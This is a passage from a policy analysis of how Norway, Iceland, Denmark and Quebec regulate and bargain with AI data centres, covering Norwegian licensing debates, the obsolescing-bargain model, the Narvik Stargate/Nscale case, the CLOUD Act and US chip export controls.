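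Stortinget's *Innstilling fra energi- og miljøkomiteen om Representantforslag*, the committee report behind the vote, records that five parties wanted the government to study a licensing system: the Conservatives, the Socialist Left, the Centre Party, the Red Party and the Greens. Only the Socialist Left, the Red Party and the Greens asked for one outright. The governing Labour Party, the Progress Party and the Liberals opposed both proposals. BAHR's *Norway and Data centres*, an analysis by another law firm, lists all five parties as supporters of licensing, which overstates their agreement.

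Supporters argued that municipalities were making decisions with national consequences case by case, often without knowing who a data centre's customers would be. They also thought the queue favoured data centres, whose owners can usually show that their projects are mature sooner than developers in other industries can. A national authority could limit the number of data centres, steer them to places that could use their waste heat, and give priority to the useful ones.

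The energy minister answered that the maturity requirements were the same for every industry, and that a fast project couldn't overtake a mature one already in the queue. The rules are neutral, but they tend to favour companies that can prove early that their projects are ready. By December 2025, data centres held 42 per cent of the capacity that Statnett had reserved for new users.

Karianne Tung, the digitalisation minister, wrote to the committee that a power shortage should be handled through energy policy, not by shutting one group of customers out of the market. She argued that a licence would make Norway less predictable for investors and might conflict with the free movement of goods and services under the agreement that ties Norway to the EU's single market. Norwegian law does not define "benefit to society", and Tung expected a definition to be hard to write and likely to go out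 of date.

The Progress Party and the Liberals preferred to build more power plants. The Liberals added that Sweden and Denmark had no comparable system and would attract investors who found Norway too difficult. They also feared more bureaucracy in a country where slow permits already delay the grid.

For AI, defining benefit is probably the hardest of these problems. A site that trains models for a foreign developer may do nothing for Norwegian users, or it may later serve Norwegian hospitals. An official would have to judge the benefit before construction, although the tenant could change within a few years. Licence conditions could help if they applied for the life of the site, but someone would have to check what the chips were used for.

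### The government changes its mind

In June the Conservatives, who had previously asked for a study, proposed a licence requirement. They feared that Norway would supply global technology companies while its own businesses, researchers and public services had no access to the computing power, according to Digi.no's *Høyre og SV etterlyser konsesjonskrav for datasentre*. Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026) reports that Tung was still calling licensing the wrong answer in July. On 9 November, the day Statnett announced its national pause, the government said it would introduce a licensing system after all.

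Reynir Jóhannesson, who heads the data centre association, said licensing would take years and wouldn't clear the queue. He told the news agency NTB that Poland had cut its queue by 90 per cent within months by making applicants put money down (Digi.no, *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner*, 2026). The government's plan covers existing data centres as well as new ones, with a transition period. Abelia, which represents technology companies, objected to rules that would apply retroactively.

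Parliament's two largest blocs then found a compromise. On 3 December, Labour, the Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats presented a joint deal. Together they hold 140 of the 169 seats. Sævold (2026), in *Datasenter-forlik på Stortinget*, gives the full text. The parties ask the government to:

- study a national licensing system, drawing on other countries' experience, including Finland's;
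- put measures in place for safe connection and controlled growth before Statnett's pause ends;
- work out a fee for large unused reservations, which companies would lose if they didn't build, with the aim of starting by 2028;
- find ways for data centres to build, finance or free up power to cover their growing needs, with the aim of starting during 2027;
- consider whether data centres should make some of their computing capacity available for Norwegian interests.

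Most of these are requests for studies, so the deal settles less than its length suggests. The reservation fee is the most likely to work quickly, and it has support from companies that would have to pay it. Microsoft favours a fee, deposit or bank guarantee that developers would forfeit if they missed their deadlines. Abelia wants companies protected when the grid company causes the delay, which seems fair.

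A condition requiring new power is more contentious. Microsoft and the Norwegian data-centre company Bulk warn that new power plants take so long to build that the condition could in practice stop new data centres. Statkraft, Norway's largest power producer, thinks long-term purchase contracts could get new plants built. But these contracts would not add electricity to the grid right away, so the deadline for new power would matter as much as the amount.

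The deal does not include the halt that several parties wanted. In November the Red Party, the Centre Party, the Socialist Left, the Christian Democrats and the Greens proposed giving data centres no new grid capacity until Parliament had debated a national plan. They also wanted to suspend the duty to connect new customers above 1 MW, according to *Flertall for strengere regulering av datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026). *Fra hasteforslag om datasenterstans til forlik* (Sævold, 2026) reports that the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats then backed the deal without the halt.

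Parliament scheduled its vote on the deal for 11 December. Statnett's pause ends by 1 August 2027, but as of November, the government did not plan to present the main principles of licensing until autumn 2027. Unless the government works faster or Statnett extends the pause, data centres could start reserving capacity again under temporary rules.

The government can also draw on work by the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public body that advises on technology policy. In 2025 the board appointed experts in energy, law and economics to study how Norway should weigh data centres against other uses of power and land. It planned to publish recommendations by the summer of 2026.

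Denmark has gone further than Norway by ranking users by what they do. Its state grid operator, Energinet, paused new capacity awards in March 2026, when it had applications for 60,000 MW against a national peak demand of just over 7,000 MW. Energinet tried stricter maturity requirements, as Norway had, but said it also needed a political decision because the law didn't allow it to choose between a hospital and a data centre. Computer Weekly's *Denmark debates 'emergency' energy plan to curb datacentres* describes the bill that followed, which put most data centres last. Those serving health care, defence or emergency services would rank higher, and others could improve their position by easing the load on the grid. Since November, households, heat pumps and critical services have gone ahead of most commercial data centres where the grid is full. This weakens the Norwegian Liberals' argument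 that investors could simply go to Denmark.

### Iceland's negotiated contracts

In Iceland, data-centre operators and power producers settle most of these questions in private negotiations over the amount of power, the price and the length of the contract. Landsvirkjun dominates the market, so an operator it turns down has few other suppliers, whereas a Norwegian operator with a grid connection can buy from many producers or on the market. The Icelandic state influences the outcome mainly as Landsvirkjun's owner.

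Landsvirkjun's recent contracts with atNorth in Akureyri and Borealis at Blönduós cover only 12 MW each. The atNorth contract lasts five years, while Landsvirkjun calls the Borealis contract long-term but doesn't specify its length. At full use, each would take about half a per cent of Iceland's electricity. Each is still large for the local industry, because all of Iceland's data centres together use only about 70 MW.

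Both sites are in the north, where weak transmission lines to the south leave some electricity without a buyer. Borealis also has data centres in Reykjavík and Reykjanesbær, in the south-west, but the new contract supports its northern campus. An operator seeking the same power near the capital would compete with more customers, including smelters. A stronger north–south link would let Landsvirkjun sell the northern surplus more widely, and data centres in the north would lose some of their advantage.

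Landsvirkjun's stated priorities are fairly general. Its chief executive, Hörður Arnarson, says data centres fully fit the company's strategy of supporting society's digital transformation. The government also sees them as an opportunity in its industrial policy, which favours productive, low-emission industries and a wider range of exports. Landsvirkjun has been less welcoming to cryptocurrency miners, and refused requests from them during the 2021–22 shortage. It can make this distinction without a legal definition of a useful data centre.

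The Icelandic system also avoids a queue full of speculative projects, because a company that signs a power contract takes on obligations as well as rights. Its weakness is that outsiders can see little of how Landsvirkjun chooses its customers. In Norway, Freyr could take its complaint to a regulator and then to an appeals board, and the arguments became public. But an operator that fails to agree on a price with Landsvirkjun may never learn whether the power company lacked water, expected a better offer or preferred another kind of customer.

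Short contracts let Landsvirkjun reconsider how it sells its power. The atNorth contract should end around 2031, when the first chips at Akureyri will probably be due for replacement. Landsvirkjun can then renew it, ask for a higher price or sell the power to someone else. In Norway, a data centre's grid connection has no expiry date.

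## Bargaining between host governments and AI developers

Before a company builds a data centre, it can compare several jurisdictions and pick the one with the best terms. Once it has built, it cannot move the buildings or the grid connection, so the government can ask for more. Mining and oil companies have long had this problem. It takes a different form for data-centre companies because their most expensive equipment can be moved and loses most of its value within a few years.

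### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain. A country that wants a copper mine starts from a weak position because nobody knows how much copper is there, and only the foreign company has the money, engineers and buyers. The government therefore grants generous terms, often for decades. If the mine does well, the risk that justified those terms is gone, and the company has put its money into shafts and railways that it can't move. By then the government has also learned how the business works. It comes to see the old contract as a bad deal and demands higher taxes, a share of the company or the whole mine.

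*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as becoming "hostages". It also revises obsolescing bargain theory so that companies and governments keep bargaining over many policies instead of reopening a single contract.

The theory fits natural resources better than manufacturing. Stephen Kobrin studied American manufacturers in developing countries in the 1980s and found that their bargains did not inherently weaken the way natural resource bargains did. A factory often depends on its parent company for new technology and foreign customers, and a government that pushed too hard would lose both.

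A data centre depends on a local resource and a large fixed investment, as a mine does, but it also needs new equipment from abroad every few years, like an electronics factory. A government that seized a data centre would get the chips, but not the AI developer's models or customers, and probably no spare parts.

### How much a host can take after construction

Once a data centre is running, the most a host can take from its owner is the difference between two amounts:

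*most the host can take = value of staying − (value of the best alternative − cost of moving)*

Staying is worth the income the owner still expects, minus the costs it has yet to pay on the present terms. Money already spent doesn't count, because leaving wouldn't recover it. If moving would lose money, the owner can close instead, so its best alternative is never worth less than zero.

Suppose that the chips in the earlier 100 MW example cost C$3 billion, and the building and grid connection cost C$1.2 billion. After electricity, staff and upkeep, the chips earn C$1.3 billion in their first year, and their earnings fall by C$200 million each year after that. They wear out after five years, having earned C$4.5 billion in total.

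The owner could move the chips to a rented hall in another country with the same power price. Moving would stop the chips for six months and cost C$200 million for transport, installation and breakages. If the chips were new, the owner would also lose C$650 million in income during the move and pay C$675 million in rent over the remaining four and a half years, at C$150 million a year. Leaving would therefore cost C$1,525 million, and the host could take up to that amount before leaving became cheaper than staying.

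The table repeats the calculation at other times, in millions of Canadian dollars and without interest. The first and last rows subtract the C$3 billion for chips the owner has not yet bought, and the first row also subtracts five years' worth of a hall's cost.

| Moment | Value of staying | Best alternative | Most the host can take | Per remaining year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 750 | 750 | 0 | 0 |
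| New chips running | 4,500 | 2,975 | 1,525 | 305 |
| Chips with two years left | 1,200 | 425 | 775 | 388 |
| Chips with one year left | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Chips worn out, new ones not yet ordered | 1,500 | 750 | 750 | 150 |

The building gives the host government some bargaining power for as long as it lasts, because the owner would have to pay for another one if it left. The chips add to that power only while they are installed and earning money. As they age, the total at stake shrinks, but moving them makes less sense, so the host could in theory take nearly everything they still earn. When they wear out, the owner must decide where to invest the next C$3 billion, and the yearly amount the host can demand falls by more than two-thirds, then doubles when the new chips arrive.

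A data centre may go through Vernon's cycle every five years or so, as its chips are replaced, while a mine goes through it only once. The host has a reason to treat the data centre's owner well each time a replacement is due. The cycle would be weaker if the owner replaced a few racks at a time, since some of the chips would always be new.

The results depend heavily on the owner's alternatives. If the owner had to wait a year for power elsewhere instead of six months, the host could take C$2.1 billion from a site with new chips. The wait may be longer than a year in much of Europe, where grid queues are long. Moving would also be harder because some countries can receive American chips only under an export licence.

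These amounts are far larger than anything hosts have tried to collect. Quebec's proposed rate would add C$57 million a year to this site's costs, less than a fifth of the C$305 million that would make leaving worthwhile with new chips. The owner would be better off moving only if the price of power reached about 41 cents per kWh. This suggests that existing AI sites will stay in Quebec whatever the regulator decides, but their owners may put the next generation of chips elsewhere.

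The company that stands to lose this money is often an operator that rents chips to the AI developer. The operator owns the stranded building and owes the bank, while the developer can leave when its contract ends, or earlier if the operator delivers late. According to a merger filing on the Narvik project published by Norway's competition authority, such customers don't need physical access to the site because the provider maintains the equipment (Konkurransetilsynet, 2025). A host that raises its charges may therefore ruin the operator without getting anything from the developer.

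### What a host can do

Refusing expansion is a host's least disruptive option, since it breaks no contract and interrupts no one's supply. Nscale, for example, wants much more power than it has in Norway, and has asked for 1,000 MW in Helgeland and 140 MW for another site in Narvik municipality (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). The Helgeland plan can go ahead only if other projects drop out of a full grid queue (Valle, 2026, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*). But a refusal is useful in bargaining only if someone has the authority to withdraw it in return for something. Quebec's minister has that authority, whereas Norwegian grid companies have to follow the queue, and Statnett's pause applies to projects regardless of merit. A company that can't expand may also build its next site elsewhere, as Nscale is doing with a gas-powered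 campus in West Virginia.

Raising the price of electricity works best where the government owns the supplier and the supplier has few competitors. Québec's government is in this position with Hydro-Québec, though the utility needs the regulator's approval to raise prices. The Norwegian government has less control. According to Baxtel's *Data Center News*, Nscale has a power purchase agreement for the first phase at Kvandal with Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, so Norway can't change the price.

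Taxes are harder to escape, because the legislature can change them without anyone's consent. How much they raise depends on what they apply to. Norwegian municipalities may tax commercial property at up to 0.7 per cent of its value a year, excluding production machinery. On a C$1.2 billion building, that is about C$8 million a year. A tax on profits may bring in little for years. Nscale lost US$1.02 billion on revenue of US$141 million in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*), although its Norwegian subsidiary could have a taxable profit when the group doesn't. Norway's parliament could create a special tax on data centres, but it would have to be acceptable to other industries and comply with European competition rules.

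Cutting off the electricity would do the most damage, because the data center's owner would still have to pay for its idle chips and buildings. But a supplier that owes firm power can't lawfully stop supplying it just to get a better deal, and Norway's new security rule in section 3-8 applies only to grid capacity that customers aren't yet using. Companies that run smelters and paper mills in the country would also notice a cutoff, and after one, companies might want a discount, a guarantee or a backup diesel plant before they signed anything else.

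Instead of money, a host government could ask for computing time for its universities or for safety conditions on how a developer uses the chips. Such requests cost the developer less than a large tax if it has spare capacity, and more if all its chips are already promised to customers.

### What a developer can do

*Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 as the main customer of Nscale's data centre in Essex. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to a long delay caused by a lack of power. In November Microsoft also turned down an option to more than double a contract in Texas, which the *Financial Times* valued at tens of billions of dollars. Customers can withdraw this freely before the chips are running, but afterwards they need to find computing capacity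 elsewhere and may still owe rent.

Companies can also spread their work over several places. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* lists Nscale sites in Norway, Iceland, Portugal and Texas. If one host raises its charges, such a company can send new chips to another site. It can't easily move work already under way, because chips are in demand and few are idle. In the example above, an owner with an empty hall that already had power could move in one month instead of six. The host could then take at most about C$1,050 million, down from C$1,525 million. Keeping that hall empty would cost C$150 million a year, which few owners would pay for protection against a stable democracy. Spreading work is also less practical for the largest training runs.

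Litigation has had mixed results. Data-centre companies persuaded a Quebec court to strike down the government's decrees on electricity rates, but Hydro-Québec kept asking for the same price. In Norway, Freyr lost its case before the energy regulator and had to appeal. Courts can make a government follow its own procedures but rarely order it to keep electricity cheap. A case can also last for much of a chip's useful life.

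A contract that fixes the price and the volume gives better protection. Power companies know this and may agree to only a few years. Landsvirkjun's contract with atNorth, for example, expires around when the operator has the least to lose by leaving. A longer contract would suit the owner of the building, who needs perhaps 20 years to recover its cost.

Investment treaties let a foreign company take a government to international arbitration, and one such case involved hydropower. In 2008 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador took over water rights, timber rights and hydroelectric assets belonging to the paper company AbitibiBowater, which was closing its last mill there. AbitibiBowater claimed compensation under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and in 2010 the Canadian federal government paid C$130 million to settle the claim, although the province had made the decision.

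American companies in Quebec can no longer take new disputes with Canada to investment arbitration, because the agreement that replaced NAFTA does not give them that right. Norway has no treaty that would let an American company take it to investment arbitration, and its 2021 trade agreement with Britain leaves out this right too, so Nscale, a British company with a Norwegian data centre, would mostly have to rely on Norwegian courts and European law. Where investment treaties apply, they protect against seizure and arbitrary treatment, so they would seldom stop a tax or price rise that applied to everyone.

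### Narvik

OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker announced Stargate Norway on 31 July 2025. They planned 230 MW at Kvandal, near Narvik, hoped to add another 290 MW, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker would each own half of the site. Nscale's *Stargate Norway* describes a facility designed for training frontier models as well as for running models.

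OpenAI had promised very little, saying in its announcement that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker" (one of the first customers). By November it had signed a letter of intent for only about 10,000 chips, according to *Aker ASA posts strong Q3 results, expands AI and real estate investments*. Microsoft had meanwhile signed a five-year contract worth US$6.2 billion. OpenAI's share was about a sixth of the more than 62,000 chips the two customers would use.

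At this stage OpenAI could withdraw at almost no cost, while Nscale and Aker needed a customer to pay for the buildings. Microsoft's contract helped them more than their association with OpenAI did. Aker (2025) said in September that cash from the contract would help fund the project.

Norway got little out of the negotiations. By November the project had secured 230 MW of grid capacity, and Norwegian law gave the grid companies no right to ask who would use the chips. According to the July announcement, Aker and Nscale would "work to provide priority access" for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, but this was a statement of intent by the two companies, and the grid connection did not depend on it.

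In March 2026 Aker exchanged its half of the joint venture for more shares in Nscale, which became the project's sole owner. In April Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 additional chips at Narvik from 2027. These were Nvidia's Rubin chips, a generation newer than those in the autumn plan. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been in talks for capacity but never reached an agreement. Aker (2026) told its shareholders that the Microsoft contract replaced OpenAI's letter of intent.

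Nobody has fully explained why the talks with OpenAI failed. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused a similar project in Britain because of energy prices and regulation. It declined to comment when ITPro asked whether the same concerns applied in Norway (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*), but said it was going ahead with its Norwegian plans and would get computing power there through Microsoft. OpenAI may therefore still use chips at Narvik through Microsoft, which is Nscale's customer.

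Losing OpenAI did Nscale little harm. It had land and a large grid reservation in a region where Statnett had just stopped granting new reservations, and Microsoft took three times as many chips as OpenAI had considered. The scarce grid connection strengthened Nscale's bargaining position, although the grid company had reserved it free of charge. The Norwegian government had no part in choosing between the two developers. Nscale (2026) did not repeat the promise of priority access for Norwegian users when it announced the new deal, and that promise would now be harder to keep because so much capacity is going to Microsoft.

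Over the summer Nscale committed itself to the site. Nscale (2026) announced in May that five lenders had committed US$790 million and might lend the same amount again for a further 115 MW. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) describes a secured loan for a 108 MW data centre, so the lenders can claim the project's assets if Nscale doesn't pay. In July Nscale formed a company with the regional power group Nordkraft to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Fenstad reports that by September Nscale had building contracts for three halls totalling 100 MW and work had begun.

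Vernon would expect Norway to become stronger at this point, and in some ways it has, because the loan and the halls can't move to Texas. Yet one of the lenders is Eksfin, Norway's state export-finance agency (The Next Web, 2026), so the state would damage its own loan if it damaged the project.

Norwegian authorities have begun to make modest demands of data centre operators. The law requires operators of large data centres to study how others could use the waste heat, and to get the study approved before construction starts. NVE says Nscale started building without one. Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) reports that NVE gave the company until 15 November to deliver the study or face a fine.

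The government's move towards licensing in November also fits the obsolescing bargain, but is only weak evidence for it. Statnett's technical problems and pressure in Parliament are enough to explain the change, and most of the sites that worried politicians had not yet been built.

The site is far behind the original plan. The companies announced up to 520 MW and have reserved 230 MW. They have contracts to build 100 MW, due for completion in 2027, but in June 2026 the connection was still 5 MW. The target of 100,000 chips by the end of the year cannot be met.

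Microsoft now has the strongest position. Rijo reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to US$88.4 billion, or about 85 per cent, of Nscale's US$103.4 billion in customer commitments. Microsoft's withdrawal from Essex showed that it may leave a site when power arrives late. Its first Narvik contract is worth about US$100 million a month on average, so Nscale can't afford a long delay there. This gives Norway some leverage over Nscale, which needs the grid connection on time. Norway has much less leverage over Microsoft, which could put the work somewhere else and leave Nscale with the data halls.

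### Rio Tinto's smelter at Straumsvík

Iceland had a similar dispute with an aluminium company, and the fixed investment gave the host less bargaining power than Vernon's theory suggests. Rio Tinto's smelter at Straumsvík, near Reykjavík, opened in 1969 and can make about 200,000 tonnes a year. At 14 MWh per tonne, that takes nearly 3 TWh, or about a seventh of Iceland's electricity. The smelter's 2010 contract with Landsvirkjun, which was due to run until 2036, had dropped an earlier link to the price of aluminium, so power stayed expensive when the metal became cheap.

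In February 2020 Rio Tinto said that the smelter was losing money and might close. In July it complained to Iceland's competition authority that Landsvirkjun was abusing its dominant position by charging Rio Tinto more than other smelters, and threatened to end the contract. The two companies agreed on new terms in February 2021. Rio Tinto withdrew the complaint and kept the smelter open.

A host's threats are weak when it has no other use for its power. Neither the smelter at Straumsvík, after half a century, nor the dams Landsvirkjun had built to supply it could be moved, so each side depended on the other. Landsvirkjun couldn't export the dams' power, and no other customer was ready to take 3 TWh a year. At an assumed price of US$35 per MWh, it would have lost about US$100 million in yearly sales. The government also had reason to want a deal, because several hundred people worked at the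 smelter.

Data centres are easier to replace than the smelter. If a 100 MW site left Norway, plenty of projects in the queue could take its place on the grid. The same is true in Quebec, where the government already has to choose among applicants. A data centre also employs few people, so its departure would affect fewer voters.

Electricity prices mattered much more to Rio Tinto than they do to an AI developer. At US$35 per MWh, power would cost US$490 per tonne of aluminium, more than a quarter of the metal's average price in 2020. Most smelters would close if the price of power doubled, but a developer with a site full of new AI chips could afford the increase. Its threat to leave over electricity prices is therefore less credible than Rio Tinto's was, at least until its chips need replacing.

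## Whose law reaches the computers

Even after an operator makes a concession to a host government, another government may be able to order it to do the opposite. International law lets a state regulate both what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. Norway and the United States can therefore both regulate a data centre in Norway with an American operator. If the site uses American-designed chips, export controls give the United States further power over it.

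### One site under several laws

Suppose an American company runs a 100 MW site near Narvik through a Norwegian subsidiary. The company owns the American-designed chips and rents them to a French developer that is training a new model.

| Government | Its link to the site | What it can order | What it can't easily do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, as host | The building, staff and power supply | Inspections, searches, customer records, emergency measures | Direct engineers who work abroad |
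| United States, as the operator's home | The parent company | Disclosure of data the company controls, or an end to service for a sanctioned customer | Enter the building |
| United States, as the source of the chips | The chips and their technology | A licence for certain deliveries, resales and uses | Take back chips already installed |

The United States has two claims because both the operator and the chips are American. If the operator were British, Britain would have the claim over the parent company. France could also regulate the developer.

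Norwegian police can enter a data center in Norway, but the disks they seize may be encrypted, and the engineers with the passwords may work in Seattle. An American prosecutor has no power to enter the building but can get an order that makes the American parent company copy files over the network, possibly without Norwegian officials ever hearing of it. The operator's home government may therefore get data more easily than the host can. The host is better placed to stop the machines, because it controls access to the building and its power supply.

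The two sets of orders can conflict. European data protection law, which Norway also applies, restricts the transfer of personal data to foreign courts and authorities, so an operator served with an American warrant may have to break one country's law to obey the other's. The law gives less protection to the French developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because most of them aren't personal data.

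An operator's home government can also make it stop serving a customer. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who then lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court itself. If Washington imposed sanctions on the French developer, the operator at Narvik would probably have to end the contract, even if Norway objected.

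### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, the best-known American law on data abroad, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress passed the act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled on the case. The act requires a provider of communications or remote computing services to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

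The act covers any such provider under American jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company with enough business in the United States. Nscale is British, but its sites in Texas and West Virginia could expose it to American orders. A company that only rents out a building and cannot access its tenants' machines would have little to disclose.

The CLOUD Act is narrower than many discussions of sovereignty suggest. It covers the disclosure of data, mainly in criminal investigations, and investigators normally need a judge's warrant to see the content of customers' files. It does not let the US government stop a training run or take over a site. American foreign-intelligence and sanctions laws are separate, so reforming the CLOUD Act would do little for customers worried about those laws.

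The act also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's investigators can send requests directly to the other's companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and Canada began negotiations in 2022. A provider can ask an American court to cancel an order that would make it break a partner country's law, if the customer is not American and lives outside the United States. Without an agreement, the provider has to rely on the courts' general willingness to consider foreign law.

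Other countries make similar demands. In September 2024, an Ontario court ordered the French company OVHcloud to hand over customer data held outside Canada, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. OVHcloud runs a large data centre at Beauharnois in Quebec, in a former aluminium smelter near the dam. A company that builds in a hydropower region may therefore expose its servers in other countries to the host's courts.

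### Who operates data centres outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often the United States could have a claim through an operator. It covers 775 projects in 123 countries, worth US$360 billion in existing and planned investment. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment, which the paper uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects described as for AI, the American shares were 27 per cent and 56 per cent.

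During 2024, the researchers used the AI search tool Perplexity to ask whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They followed up unclear results with ordinary searches and checked every entry by hand. This method finds publicised projects more easily than quiet ones, and mentioning large companies in the question may have favoured well-known names. The sample includes announced projects as well as finished ones, so some of the investment may never happen.

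The researchers assigned nationality according to where the operator had its headquarters. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They began with a list of well-known firms, including the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Equinix, and checked that each had acted as an operator in the project. The category is broad enough to include Equinix, which mostly rents space to customers with their own servers, so an American order to Equinix would yield much less than one to Amazon.

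| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% |

Richardson and colleagues say foreign companies operated about 53 per cent of the investment, but that figure seems to include Chinese companies inside China. Without them, the share is about 49 per cent. The researchers found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries, including Norway.

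By one estimate, the United States could have a legal claim on 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. This estimate adds the 54 per cent that a market research company places on American soil to 48 per cent of the remainder, and it counts every project with an unknown operator as non-American. If American companies ran three-quarters of the investment abroad, as they did where the operator was known, the total would be close to 90 per cent. But Chinese data centres are probably under-represented, and including more of them would lower the total. American claims are therefore widespread, but the 76 per cent figure could easily be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction.

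The study's data collection ended before OpenAI announced its project in Narvik, Norway. Under the study's definition, both Nscale, which runs the site, and Microsoft, which provides cloud services from it, could count as operators. The building could therefore count towards the American share, although it belongs to Nscale, a British company.

### Legal claims and working control

A legal claim gives a government grounds to issue an order, but the order works only if someone carries it out. Richardson and colleagues say this depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. Several governments can have a claim on the same site, and the researchers expect that the United States will have to negotiate many of its claims with host countries. An American parent company would probably obey a court order, because ignoring it would risk fines and prosecution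 at home, but its Norwegian employees might still refuse to do something that Norwegian law forbids.

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, starts from who can run the machines and separates legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and ownership, from operational sovereignty. A region, company or state has operational sovereignty if it can see what its systems are doing, decide what to change, check the decision and carry it out, and if it has enough power, cooling and network capacity.

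By this standard, Norway has only part of what it would need at the hypothetical Narvik site. It has the electricity, the cold air and the fibre, but the operator's engineers can see, stop and move the jobs running on the chips. In *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), Cruzes adds that judging sovereignty by where data is stored can overstate a country's control, because control also depends on ownership and supply chains.

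Cruzes works for Ciena, which makes optical network equipment, though the papers present personal views. The papers offer a way to think about control and don't measure how much any host has. They also draw a sharper line between law and operations than exists in practice. For example, Norway can legally require operators to run their services from inside the country in a crisis, and that power gives it practical control if the operators have prepared for such an order.

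### American chip export controls

American export controls apply to many advanced chips even after they leave the United States, and even if they were made in Taiwan. A company in Norway may therefore need American permission to resell them or pass them to a new user. The controls matter for nearly every AI site, since Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had the information.

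The latest US rule deals with rented computing. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still use someone else's chips over the internet. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, says the new rule should prevent this in data centres outside the United States and China.

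The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The law firm says it took effect on 19 November 2026. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported three days earlier that the rule would take effect after 90 days, but the law firm's account is more detailed and dates from the day of publication.

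At the hypothetical Narvik site, the French customer would not trigger this requirement, but a Chinese customer could, even if a Norwegian company owned the data centre. Green Mountain runs a site at Hamar for TikTok, whose founding company, ByteDance, has its headquarters in Beijing. The rule would not affect storing videos on ordinary servers there, but Green Mountain would probably need an American licence if it bought advanced AI chips for a ByteDance company to use at the site.

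The rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Canada, Norway and Iceland are not on this list, so ordinary deliveries there for customers from friendly countries should still be possible without a licence. In Brazil, a large hydropower producer, the rules can favour American operators. Morrison Foerster describes an exemption for qualifying buyers and users with an American headquarters or parent, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. A Brazilian-owned data centre would normally need a licence for the same chips.

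Friendly countries can't take their current position for granted. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Canada and Norway were among 18 close partners that could import advanced chips with few limits. Iceland, although a NATO member, was in the middle group, where most countries faced a limit equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years.

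With their servers and cooling, 50,000 H100s would draw roughly 70 MW, about as much as all of Iceland's data centres use now. Large companies from the United States or the 18 partner countries could apply for permission to install more, so the limit would have been hardest on Icelandic operators. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. During those months, US policy had twice changed how much frontier compute Iceland could expect to host, without any change in Iceland's dams or alliances.

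Export controls work slowly on a site that already has its chips. Washington can block further deliveries, spare parts and technical help, but the installed machines would keep running for a time. The threat of a cutoff becomes more serious as the chips near the end of their working lives, which is also when the owner has the most freedom to leave the host.

### What Norway requires operators to disclose

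Norway's Data Centre Regulation took effect on 1 January 2025. Sands' *Data Centre Regulation* explains that every data centre with more than 0.5 MW of subscribed capacity must register with the authorities. The operator must give its identity, the data centre's location and a contact person. It must also assess risks, control access to the site, and prepare for fires, power cuts and other emergencies. The authorities can demand documents and order improvements, and operators can appeal.

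Rule changes that took effect on 1 July 2026 give the Norwegian authorities more information about who uses each data centre. According to CMS, operators must now keep up-to-date records of their customers' names, contact details and the location of their equipment, and must name the building's owner when they register. They also need a representative in Norway with enough authority and knowledge to answer official requests, so an American company can't simply refer the police to its head office.

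The communications authority, the National Security Authority, the Police Security Service, the police and prosecutors can all ask for information about specified customers. The conditions differ between them, but the main grounds are protecting national security and preventing and investigating crime. Operators have to answer by set deadlines, even outside business hours, and may face fines for intentional or negligent breaches.

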